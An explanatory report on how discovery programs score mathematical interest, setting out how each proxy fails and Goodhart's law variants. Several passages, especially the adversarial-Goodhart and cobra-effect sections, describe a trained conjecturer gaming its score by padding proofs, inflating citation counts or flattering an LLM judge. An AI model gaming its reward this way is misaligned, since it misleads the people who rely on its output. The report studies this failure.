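# Goodhart's law in automated mathematical discovery: what happens when a program optimises a stand-in for interestingness

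## Automated mathematical discovery and why it needs a measure of interest

In automated mathematical discovery, a computer program proposes its own definitions and statements and tries to prove the statements. In automated theorem proving, by contrast, a person chooses the statement and the program only looks for a proof. Discovery programs produce far more than anyone can read, so they rank their output by a computable score that stands in for mathematical interest. Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. Applied to discovery programs, it predicts that selecting hard for high scores will yield mathematics that scores well but interests nobody.

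In this report, a definition introduces a concept, such as "prime number", in terms of concepts already available. A conjecture is a precise statement whose truth is not yet settled, and a theorem is a statement with a proof. A formal library is a collection of definitions and theorems written in a language a computer can check. The standard example is Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, which is software for writing proofs that a machine can verify. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes Mathlib as one collaboratively written body of mathematics in which every theorem has a machine-checked proof.

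### The discovery loop

Discovery programs work in quite different ways, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes them with one schematic agent. The agent holds a corpus of known definitions, theorems and proofs, along with learned parameters such as the weights of a neural network. It repeats four steps.

1. **Goal generation.** The agent picks a statement to prove or a problem to solve. An outsider may supply it, or the agent may generate it from the corpus. The component that proposes new statements is the conjecturer.
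2. **Attempt.** The prover, the component that searches for proofs, works on the statement for a limited time. The agent stores a successful proof, and saves partial results from a failed one.
3. **Learning and abstraction.** The results serve as training data for the prover and the conjecturer. If the same construction keeps turning up in proofs, the agent may give it a name, which makes it a new definition.
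4. **Curation.** The agent decides which of the new items to add to the corpus, and may delete old ones.

A program can generate conjectures with simple methods. One is to apply rules of inference that do not preserve truth, such as guessing "B implies A" from "A implies B". Another is to search stored examples for a property they all share and guess that it always holds. Such guesses are often wrong, but as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, they are right far more often than random statements, and the prover can sort the true from the false.

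The hard part is choosing what to pursue and what to keep. A prover has a clear training signal, since it either finds a proof or does not. Barkeshli and colleagues write that nobody knows which objective function (the quantity a learning procedure tries to increase) to optimise for exploring mathematics and making new concepts. Rewarding every new state works for a program learning its way through a maze, but not in mathematics, where new statements are easy to generate and only some of them matter. Mistakes in curation also accumulate, because whatever enters the corpus in one round becomes raw material for the next.

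### An example from divisibility

HR, which Simon Colton developed in the late 1990s, shows how little a program needs to get started. According to *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011), Colton began from the observation that one can understand a complex concept by breaking it down, in small steps, into simpler ones. HR does the reverse, using a set of production rules that each make a small change to existing concepts to produce a new one.

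A program can start with the positive whole numbers and the relation "d divides n". A counting rule turns this relation into a new function, the number of divisors of n. For example, 6 has four divisors: 1, 2, 3 and 6. Another rule fixes the number of divisors at a chosen value, and each value defines a class of numbers.

| Number of divisors | Smallest members | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the number 1 alone |
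| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | the primes |
| 3 | 4, 9, 25, 49 | squares of primes |
| 4 | 6, 8, 10, 14 | products of two different primes, and cubes of primes |
| 5 | 16, 81, 625 | fourth powers of primes |
| 14 | 192, 320, 448 | the sixth power of one prime times another prime, and thirteenth powers of primes |

The program reaches the primes, arguably the most important concept in number theory, in two steps from "divides". The same two steps also produce the numbers with exactly fourteen divisors, which are not nearly as important.

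Conjectures are just as easy to generate. Every number in the third row is a perfect square, so the program may conjecture, correctly, that any number with exactly three divisors is a square. The converse, that every square has exactly three divisors, fails at 16, which has five. The proof of the true statement also gives a more general theorem. The divisors of n come in pairs, d with n/d, so their count is odd exactly when some d equals n/d, which means that n is a square. A program without this theorem can go on indefinitely, proving that numbers with five divisors are squares, then numbers with seven, then nine. Each result is correct and new to the corpus, but none is worth keeping once the corpus contains the general theorem.

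Combining definitions makes the problem much worse. Consider the numbers n such that n has exactly k divisors and n + g has exactly m. Letting k, m and g each run from 1 to 100 gives a million definitions that differ only in these parameters. Setting all three to 2 picks out the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, which number theorists have studied for more than a century. Setting k to 6, m to 10 and g to 31 gives a set that contains 657 and that nobody has had a reason to study.

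### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and rules of the system. For practical purposes, this settles whether a theorem is true. But the checker does not assess whether the theorem is worth having, so it accepts the result about five divisors as well as the result about squares.

A program could list every theorem in turn without judging any of them. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described such a procedure in 1957. It starts with the axioms, applies every rule in every possible way, and keeps applying the rules to the results. They named it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. In principle it reaches every provable statement. Barkeshli and colleagues show what it would mostly find, using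 an example they call silly. A program starts with k true statements and, at each stage, joins every pair from the previous stage with the word "and". Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, reaching k^(2^j) after j stages. Ten statements become about 10³² after five stages, all of them true and none adding any information to the original ten.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics as an endlessly branching tree of theorems in which the ones that interest people form a very thin path. Gangloff suggests that the path is thin because the purpose of pure mathematics is to build a minimal framework of concepts from which people can reconstruct the rest, and a result is interesting if it belongs in that framework. The theorem about squares would qualify, since a family of smaller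 results follows immediately from it.

A faulty measure of interest is harder to detect than a faulty test of truth. A bug in a proof checker can let a false statement into the library. In standard logic a contradiction makes everything provable, including 0 = 1, so there is a good chance that someone will notice the fault. A counterexample or a second, independently written checker can expose it, and the maintainers can then recheck the whole library with the repaired checker. A bad measure of interest does not make any theorem false, so no contradiction or counterexample will reveal it. The only symptom is that mathematicians find the output dull, and they do not always agree about that. The ten criteria that Barkeshli and colleagues set for an autonomous discovery agent take this into account. The agent should single out a small number of its proposals as discoveries, and something independent,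 such as human evaluation, should validate the choice.

Progress in automated proving has made the need for a measure of interest more pressing. Gangloff cites two results from 2026. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. In both cases, people had fixed the target in advance. A program that sets its own targets has no such guide, and as statements become easier to generate and prove, choosing which ones to pursue becomes the bottleneck.

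Interest may not be reducible to a formula. Aggarwal and colleagues doubt that a program can directly optimise the qualities people value in mathematics, except in restricted cases. They think mathematical value results from several pressures, including proof, experiment and refutation, and depends on what mathematicians have already explored. Barkeshli and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that human biology, social life and the needs of science shape what people find interesting, but think interest may also have an objective component that a machine could compute.

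Builders of discovery programs cannot wait for an answer to what makes mathematics interesting, so their programs compute a score instead. The property they want more of, here interestingness, is called the goal and written G in formulas. The score is called the proxy and written M.

### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people held had a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it did. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending, reasoning that a stable relation would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits,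 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relation broke down within a couple of years.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest. At times, some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. He also noticed that, across developed countries, the relation that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relation for a narrower definition of money, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed stable through 1973.

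He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, reproduces the standard wording, in which any regularity that economists find in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

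The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, and adapts a line by Keith Hoskin. Her wording spread the idea well beyond economics. It also left out the word "tend", which makes the claim absolute.

The psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion through work on evaluating social programmes. Campbell (2011), an essay that dates from the mid-1970s, states that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Several of his examples involve cheating. Contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, taught the answers to questions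 on the final test. In his Soviet example, a nail factory met its targets without cheating. It made the largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output, and the smallest when they judged it by the number of items. The output figures could be accurate while the country still lacked the nails it needed. A discovery program with a badly chosen score has much the same problem, because its theorems are genuine but too many of them are uninteresting.

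### When a proxy fails

Goodhart's law can harm a discovery program only if three conditions hold. First, the proxy must be imperfect, so that some results score high without being interesting. Second, the program must use the proxy to select results, because a score computed only to describe a finished library doesn't change its contents. Third, the selection must be strong enough to reach cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. The strength of selection is usually called optimisation pressure. One simple measure of it is the number of candidates from which the program keeps the best, though training a conjecturer to produce high-scoring statements also exerts optimisation pressure.

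The divisor example can illustrate all three. Suppose a program scores each concept by the number of theorems it has proved about it. This is reasonable because important concepts do gather theorems, and the primes might well come out on top among the first handful of concepts. Now suppose the program considers numbers with exactly k divisors for larger and larger k. When k is prime, such a number must be a single prime raised to the power k − 1. It is therefore a perfect d-th power for every d that divides k − 1, and each d greater than 1 supplies a theorem. Numbers with exactly 13 divisors yield five theorems: they are all squares, cubes, fourth powers, sixth powers and twelfth powers. Numbers with exactly 61 divisors yield eleven, and numbers with exactly 2,521 divisors yield forty-seven, although the smallest of these numbers has 759 digits. A program that compares ten concepts may never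 encounter such concepts, but one that compares many thousands can fill the top of its ranking with them.

Steele's point about institutions also applies here. Mathematicians seldom write a long proof of a statement they do not care about, so in a library that people wrote, the length of a proof is probably some guide to interest. That relation depends on the mathematicians' habits, and it may disappear when a program is willing to write a long proof of anything.

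Barkeshli and colleagues argue that a computable reward could still have the same optima as the true quality of mathematics, even though it may look like a poor and noisy approximation, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. This is a reasonable hope when the score's errors are random. But the error in the divisor example's theorem count is entirely systematic, and a longer search only finds larger instances of it.

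## Stand-ins for interestingness: how each is computed and where it fails on paper

Early discovery programs such as HR combined several hand-written measures of interest. According to Gangloff, most current systems select their output with a single proxy, such as the proof/statement ratio or a language model's judgment. Each proxy below rests on a sensible idea about what makes mathematics interesting, but each has counterexamples that a reader can work out on paper.

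### The proof/statement ratio

The proof/statement ratio is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very high. It states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, which fits on one line, while the proof draws on large parts of modern number theory. Such theorems are valuable, according to Barkeshli and colleagues, because anyone who can quote one avoids the complicated argument behind it.

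There is some evidence that proof length tracks difficulty. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) compares two ways of getting a language model to generate theorems. One method produced 328 theorems per run on average, but none of its 20 runs reached a chosen target theorem. The other produced 106 per run, including some with longer proofs, and reached the target in 5 of 20 runs. This evidence is thin because there was only one target. Even if proof length does track difficulty, a theorem can be difficult without being interesting.

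The simplest counterexample is routine computation. To prove by trial division that 1,000,003 is prime, a program checks that none of the 168 primes below 1,000 divides it. For 1,000,000,000,039, it checks the 78,498 primes below a million. The second statement is only six digits longer than the first, but its proof is more than 400 times as long. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. If you multiply the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that is not in the list. The ratio of proof length to statement length is therefore far higher for the primality of 1,000,000,000,039 than for Euclid's theorem, so a program using it would rank the primality result as far more interesting.

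Trial division is a clumsy method, and number theorists know much shorter proofs that a large number is prime. But a program that scores its own proofs by length has no incentive to look for them. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best possible proof. They define the efficiency of a proposition P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the smallest total length of all the statements in any proof of P. No program can compute m(P) over the whole of formal mathematics. It can do so only over a finite part, such as everything within a fixed number of deductions from the axioms, so in practice a program is likely to fall back on the best proof it has found.

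Even the length of a theorem's shortest possible proof can be a poor guide to its interest. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) describe a family of theorems, each stating that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that, if the system is consistent and rich enough, its own proofs of this statement must have a length of at least the order of √k. Writing k as 10^100 takes only a few symbols, but the proof then needs roughly 10^50 symbols or more. Aksenov and colleagues get far larger ratios of proof length to statement length by taking k from the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. They regard these theorems as logical curiosities, since they differ only in the value of k. No program could write out the extreme cases, but one could keep raising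 its score by starting with small values of k and working upwards.

Logical formulas are another large source of examples. A formula with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion possible assignments. Aksenov and colleagues argue that, for a typical formula that is never true, any proof of this essentially has to check every assignment, and no system of definitions will shorten the proof much. They place such theorems outside human mathematics.

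A program that maximised the ratio would therefore fill its library with computations and exhaustive checks. It would neglect results with short proofs, and definitions, which have no proof and score zero. It could also score higher by avoiding good lemmas, because a lemma that shortens a theorem's proof lowers that theorem's score.

### Compression gain

A theorem can also be valuable because it shortens other proofs. Compression gain estimates how much a library saves by stating a result once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed. Gangloff computes it as

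max(u − 1, 0) × proof length − statement length,

where u is the number of proofs that use the result. Without the theorem, each of the u proofs would have to contain the whole argument. With it, the library holds one copy of the proof and one statement. Take a theorem with a statement of 20 symbols and a proof of 200. If six proofs use it, the gain is 5 × 200 − 20 = 980 symbols. If only one proof uses it, stating it separately saves nothing and adds 20 symbols, so the gain is −20.

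Other invented cases show where the formula goes wrong.

| Result | Statement length | Proof length | Uses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem from the text | 20 | 200 | 6 | 980 |
| Same theorem, clumsier proof | 20 | 400 | 6 | 1,980 |
| Trivial lemma, such as n + 0 = n | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 4,975 |
| Landmark theorem that no later proof uses | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −20 |

The clumsier proof roughly doubles the theorem's score without making the theorem any better. The trivial lemma scores highest partly because the formula ignores the symbols needed to cite a result. At six symbols per citation, a thousand citations would add more symbols than the lemma saves. The landmark theorem gets a negative score, as does every other theorem that nothing uses yet. This is awkward for a discovery program, which has to judge a result when it finds it, before any later proof can use it.

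A program that writes its own library also controls u, the number of uses. For example, each time it uses the theorem that a number with an odd number of divisors is a square to prove a dull special case, the theorem's gain rises by the full length of the theorem's proof. This theorem deserves a good score, but the program can inflate the score of any result that has special cases in the same way.

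*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) suggests a more ambitious version of the idea, in which a good library is small but leaves many provable statements within a few steps of what it contains. A new theorem is useful if adding it brings many more provable statements within k steps, relative to the space it takes up. This deals well with some kinds of clutter. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gives one theorem that takes about as much space as the original hundred, so the library gains nothing. An ugly variant of a known theorem also adds nothing if it is no shorter and no more helpful in other proofs.

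Bengio and Whitammer accept that their objective takes too much computation to calculate directly, and suggest that it may be enough to look at how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem. This leads back to u and its problems. Someone also has to decide which provable statements are worth reaching. Any theorem brings new statements within one step, because a program can join it with "and" to everything else in the library. If all provable statements count equally, these conjunctions may outweigh the useful consequences.

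Aksenov and colleagues measure how much earlier definitions shorten a result. Mathematicians shorten results by building definitions on other definitions, much as decimal notation shortens a number n from n strokes to about log n digits. The researchers calculated how long each entry in Mathlib would be if every defined term were repeatedly replaced by its definition until only Lean's primitive terms remained. The longest entry came to about 10^104 terms. Expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions, while the typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost any depth. They conclude that human mathematics occupies a thin, highly compressible part of formal mathematics, and propose the ratio of expanded length to written length as a measure of "taste". An exploring program could track this ratio to stay close to the mathematics people care about.

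Aksenov and colleagues' data contain a counterexample. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinitely small quantities, called infinitesimals, and Mathlib has an entry stating that zero is one of them. This fact is trivial, but the entry is 8 tokens long and expands to 3.6 × 10^31 terms, a ratio of more than 10^30. Trivial remarks about any sufficiently abstract object will score just as well. They acknowledge that the measure may bias a program towards abstraction for its own sake. The measure would also undervalue elementary results, whose statements and proofs use few layers of definitions.

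They propose a refinement based on PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary reader wanders through the library. At each step, with probability α, the reader moves from the current result to one that it uses. Otherwise the reader jumps to a random entry, favouring those that score well on a weighted average of the taste measure and the proof/statement ratio. A result's final score is the share of time the reader spends there, so a result gains when other high-scoring results use it. If α is too high, the reader spends nearly all the time at the axioms, and if it is too low, the old scores determine the new ones. Website owners learned to raise their PageRank by creating pages that linked to their own, and a program that writes its own theorems could raise scores in much the same way.

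Another approach is to rewrite the whole corpus and see how much shorter it gets. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a formula of this kind from work on program synthesis, where the value of a new abstraction A for a corpus P is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A).

This takes the length of citations into account, but the result depends on what is already in the corpus. Suppose a program has stored the million definitions of the form "n has exactly k divisors and n + g has exactly m". A single template with k, m and g as parameters would shorten them all. It would get a very high score, but only because the program had filled the corpus with clutter.

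### Being barely provable

A statement is barely provable if the prover can only just prove it, for instance in one attempt out of 32. This proxy gives such statements the highest score and gives zero to statements that the prover always or never proves. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the discovery program Minimo derives a signal of this kind from its proof search and uses it to train its conjecturer. Teachers choose exercises in a similar way, since students learn little from problems that are far too easy or far too hard.

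But a good exercise need not be an interesting theorem. A prover with a built-in arithmetic procedure can confirm the product of two 30-digit numbers at once, while a language model that has to write out every step might succeed once in 32 attempts. The same equation is then worthless as an exercise for the first prover and ideal for the second. There are almost 10^60 such pairs of numbers, so the second prover's conjecturer could keep producing these equations for a long time.

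In a simple model, Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with the complexity of the shortest one. If each extra step doubles the search time, a prover given a thousand times as long can find proofs only about ten steps longer. In this model, the proxy selects barely provable statements, those whose shortest proof is near the prover's current limit, regardless of what they are about.

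A conjecturer could also start from an easy statement and disguise it, by expanding its definitions or adding irrelevant assumptions, until the prover's success rate fell to the desired level. Even undisguised, dull statements are not always easy. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,500 Mathlib theorems. A prover then had eight attempts at each variant that Lean accepted as well formed, with the original theorem as a hint. It proved 58% of the trivial variants but only 25% of the generalisations. Some of the unproved generalisations were presumably false, but others may have been true, dull and hard for that prover.

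The proxy gives a score of zero to important results that are too easy or too hard for the prover. Euclid's theorem scores zero with a good prover because it is too easy. A conjecture far beyond the prover's reach also scores zero, even if it would be worth years of work. Bengio and Whitammer give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which led to modern algebraic number theory during the centuries it went unproved.

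### Novelty and surprise

Mathematicians rarely want to read a theorem they already know, which is why many programs look for novelty. Gangloff uses a language model to turn each statement into a list of numbers, and defines novelty as one minus the similarity to the closest earlier statement in the library. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a logical test instead, in which a theorem is new if the program cannot easily prove it from the results it already has.

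Gangloff points out that a dull generalisation is new even if its proof is a routine adaptation of an old one. For instance, with small changes, the usual proof that √2 is irrational also shows that the k-th root of any prime is irrational for every integer k ≥ 2. A program can then move on to products of two different primes, and so on, producing a new theorem each time.

The opposite case is a reformulation that adds no new fact but makes many proofs shorter. An example is the notation a ≡ b (mod n), which Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced in 1801. It means only that n divides a − b, but it turns divisibility into a kind of equation. Since 10 ≡ 1 (mod 9), every power of 10 is also ≡ 1 (mod 9), so every whole number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits when divided by 9. Under the logical test, the basic facts about the notation would hardly count as new, because they follow almost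 immediately from the definition.

Surprise depends on what a learner expects. If the learner gives a statement probability P of being true, and it turns out to be true, the surprise is −log₂ P bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that surprising theorems tend to be useful. They draw on active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training examples, and illustrate its advantage with a guessing game. A player can find a hidden number between 1 and a million in about 20 questions by always asking whether it lies above the middle of the remaining range, which is the question whose answer is least certain. Before a proof exists, a program can use the expected surprise, which is greatest when the program thinks the statement is as likely to be true as false.

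The expected surprise is as large as possible for the statement "the billionth decimal digit of π is even", because a learner that has not computed the digit can only guess. The same is true of the digits that follow. Each answer in the guessing game helps to locate the same hidden number, but knowing one digit of π does not help in guessing the next, so a program could collect surprising facts of this kind forever and learn nothing else.

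A program that maximised surprise would face a mathematical version of the noisy-TV problem, which *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it observes will get stuck watching television static, because static is always unpredictable. The program would also undervalue proofs of things that everyone already believed. Hardly anyone doubted the Kepler conjecture, which states that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible packing of equal spheres, but its proof was a major achievement.

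### Compression progress as an answer to noise

Jürgen Schmidhuber addresses this problem by rewarding improvement in the learner's ability to compress what it has observed. The learner uses a model, which may include general rules, to store data in a shorter form. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. An object is interesting to the extent that taking it in reduces this total. Schmidhuber calls the reduction "compression progress".

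Suppose the learner has stored all the numbers up to 10,000 that have an odd number of divisors. There are 100 of them, and each takes 14 bits, so the list takes 1,400 bits. The learner then finds that they are exactly the squares. If that rule takes 100 bits to describe, the learner has made 1,300 bits of progress. With a list of 100 random numbers, it would find no such rule and make no progress. A thousand digits of π take about 3,300 bits and look random to most learners. A learner that recognises them can replace them with a short program that computes π. It makes a lot of progress once, but none from further digits.

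Compression progress also rewards useful reformulations. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish new objects that have patterns of their own from those that let the learner describe older material more briefly. Gauss's notation is of the second kind, because it shortens arguments that mathematicians already had.

The main weakness is that progress depends on the learner. A program that starts with no arithmetic can make a lot of progress on facts that every schoolchild knows. It can also make up its own puzzles. For example, it could fill its memory with the values of an arbitrary cubic polynomial, then work out the polynomial and replace the list with its four coefficients. Once it has a general method for cubics, it can keep making real progress on quartics, or on sequences that follow some other arbitrary rule, without producing anything a mathematician would want to read.

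Another problem is that a program can measure compression progress only after learning, but it needs to know beforehand where to spend its effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why it is difficult to train a second model to predict the progress. The values it must predict keep changing as the learner improves, each one may require a full round of training to obtain, and it is hard to tell which examples caused an improvement.

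They therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress even in principle. They represent everything the learner knows, together with the new object, as a binary string x. For each time limit r, let K^r(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As r grows, K^r(x) never rises, and each fall is a breakthrough because more computing time has revealed a shorter description. The question is whether someone who has followed this curve up to some limit can tell if it will fall again.

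Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another breakthrough depends mainly on the time since the last one, and falls exponentially as that time grows. Expected progress also depends on how the strings are assumed to arise, and is quadratically higher if strings with short descriptions are more likely than if only length matters. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer, including the cellular automaton Rule 110, agreed with these trends.

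This gives some support to the common-sense rule of continuing with what has recently worked. But the theorems concern strings drawn from particular probability distributions, and mathematicians do not choose their problems that way. A program that dropped every question after a long period without progress would probably save a lot of effort, but it would also abandon the few old problems that a new idea solves decades later.

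### The verdict of a language-model judge

The remaining proxy replaces the formula with a language model that reads a result and rates how interesting it is. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) makes an influential case for this approach, for agents that learn an endless series of tasks in simulated worlds. These agents face much the same problem as a discovery program, because they could learn infinitely many tasks and most of them are pointless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent spends forever rearranging silverware into slightly different positions.

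Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording. Researchers had tried for years to reward agents for novelty, diversity or exploration, which meant turning these qualities into numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents optimising these numbers often scored well without achieving the goal. An agent rewarded for novelty, for instance, can generate many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues think more hand-written criteria are unlikely to do better.

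Their alternative starts from the fact that people can often recognise something interesting without being able to define what makes it so. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which people often say what they find interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues argue that these models have therefore absorbed human notions of interestingness, and that a program can query them to judge what is interesting.

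OMNI combines this judgement with a measure of learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The agent practises tasks with high learning progress more often, but a language model labels some tasks as boring, and OMNI multiplies their weights by 0.001. For a test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were extremely hard. The boring tasks were numerical variations such as "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10, much like the variations on numbers with exactly k divisors. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 easier tasks and none on the hard ones, it would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting tasks without the filter, and more than 99% with a filter that made no mistakes.

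Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI outperformed both random choice of tasks and learning progress alone, in Crafter and two other environments. This is good evidence that a language model can filter out obvious repetition, but weaker evidence about Goodhart's law. The Crafter tasks came from a fixed list, so no program was generating new tasks to score well with the model, and the researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting.

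The judge's verdict is also a proxy, so Zhang and colleagues' argument against hand-written formulas applies to it too. A conjecturer that trains on the verdict may learn which words and topics get favourable verdicts. The judge may be a much better proxy than a formula, but its errors are harder to anticipate. The counterexamples to the proof/statement ratio follow from its definition, whereas finding a judge's errors usually requires running it.

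The wording of the question also matters. Gangloff's judge rates a result from 0, for "a routine technical lemma", to 9, for "a famous landmark theorem". A new result cannot be famous yet, however good it is. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses more detailed instructions. The judge can search the literature and run computations before it gives separate scores from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new mechanisms. A conjecture gets the top score for ambition if it is a major open problem, and for new mechanisms if it needs fundamentally new ideas. Both scores reward difficulty, but a difficult conjecture can still be arbitrary. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly 2 apart is a classic conjecture. The same claim about pairs exactly 1,234,568 apart is probably about as hard, but nobody has a special reason to care about that number. A program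 that added up the three scores could rate the second conjecture almost as highly as the first.

Close variants are difficult for a judge in practice as well. For his test with dull variants, Gangloff grouped each real theorem with the variants that the prover had proved. With trivial variants excluded, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for random choice. In more than half of the groups, it still ranked a dull variant above the theorem that mathematicians had kept. This is a serious limitation for a discovery program, which can easily generate dozens of variants of everything it finds.

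Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that judges of this kind have worked in practice, but question how far the approach will generalise. OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, and a program that knows different things and learns differently may benefit from something else. They also doubt that a language model can distinguish promising directions from dead ends in areas no human has explored. These objections matter less if the aim is mathematics that today's mathematicians find interesting. But a program that relied entirely on such a judge might still neglect unfamiliar ideas, including some that mathematicians would value after working with them.

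### From counterexamples to failure rates

One counterexample shows that a proxy is imperfect, but not how often a program will select such cases. That depends on how common they are among the program's candidates and how many candidates it compares. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a dull result that scores higher than any interesting one. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will choose such a result in about one search in 1,000, while a program that keeps the highest-scoring of 100,000 will do so almost every time.

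Counterexamples that come in infinite families are therefore more worrying than isolated ones. Mathlib's entry about zero is an isolated case in a library that people wrote, and a curator could remove it by hand. The primality proofs and the statements about k form infinite families in which the score keeps rising, so a program that finds one member can easily find a better-scoring one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes the related point that how badly selection fails depends on how often extreme values occur, both in the goal and in the gap between the proxy and the goal. If extreme gaps are common enough, selecting for the proxy can do unlimited harm to the goal.

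## Theory: when stronger selection on a proxy helps, stalls or harms

Selecting harder on an imperfect proxy can raise the goal, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on why the proxy and the goal differ. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four variants. In their basic model, a regulator values each state of the world by the goal G but can observe only the proxy M, and so keeps the states in which M exceeds some threshold. For a discovery program, the states are candidate results, and the regulator is whoever applies the score. Manheim and Garrabrant take their examples from fields such as schooling and wind power, so the mathematical examples below are illustrations that don't come from their paper.

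### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. A language-model judge may rate the same theorem 5 on one run and 7 on the next. A program that keeps the theorem with the highest rating selects partly for interest and partly for luck, so the winner is usually less interesting than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant of Goodhart's law because it affects every inexact measure.

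Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those used to check the proxy. Suppose researchers find that the proof/statement ratio closely matches mathematicians' opinions of 500 textbook theorems. Their sample will contain nothing like the theorems stating that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, yet a program that maximises the ratio will select them. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The researchers may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line that works for proofs of up to fifty pages but fails at five thousand. Or the relation itself may change at some point, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. What proof length indicates could change in this way once programs write the proofs.

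Causal Goodhart occurs when a program changes something that accompanies the goal but does not cause it. Major theorems often have long proofs because deep problems tend to need long arguments, but a program can also lengthen a proof by padding it, for instance by proving the same lemma twice. This raises M without making the theorem more interesting. The risk exists only if the program can change the proofs. Ranking the theorems already in Mathlib by proof length does not change any proof, so the ranking may suffer from noise or unfamiliar cases, but not from padding.

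In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims exploits the proxy. A conjecturer might learn that its judge gives higher scores to statements with a remark about a famous open problem, and attach such a remark to everything it produces. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such an agent can use any of the other mechanisms. It can amplify the noise, steer selection towards unfamiliar cases, or interfere with whatever connects the score to the goal.

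Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest as a rough rule that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation becomes stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. But padding a proof takes no search, so a program could run into the causal variant from the start. More usefully, they warn that a designer who has dealt with the noise in a score has no reason to think the other problems are gone.

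### Is a trained conjecturer an adversary?

A conjecturer can fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions of adversarial cases without having a hidden plan. In one kind of case, an agent with its own goals acts knowing that the regulator will select on M. In another, the regulator creates the conflict by rewarding the agent for M. They call this second kind a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. Training a conjecturer on a judge's verdict looks much like this second kind.

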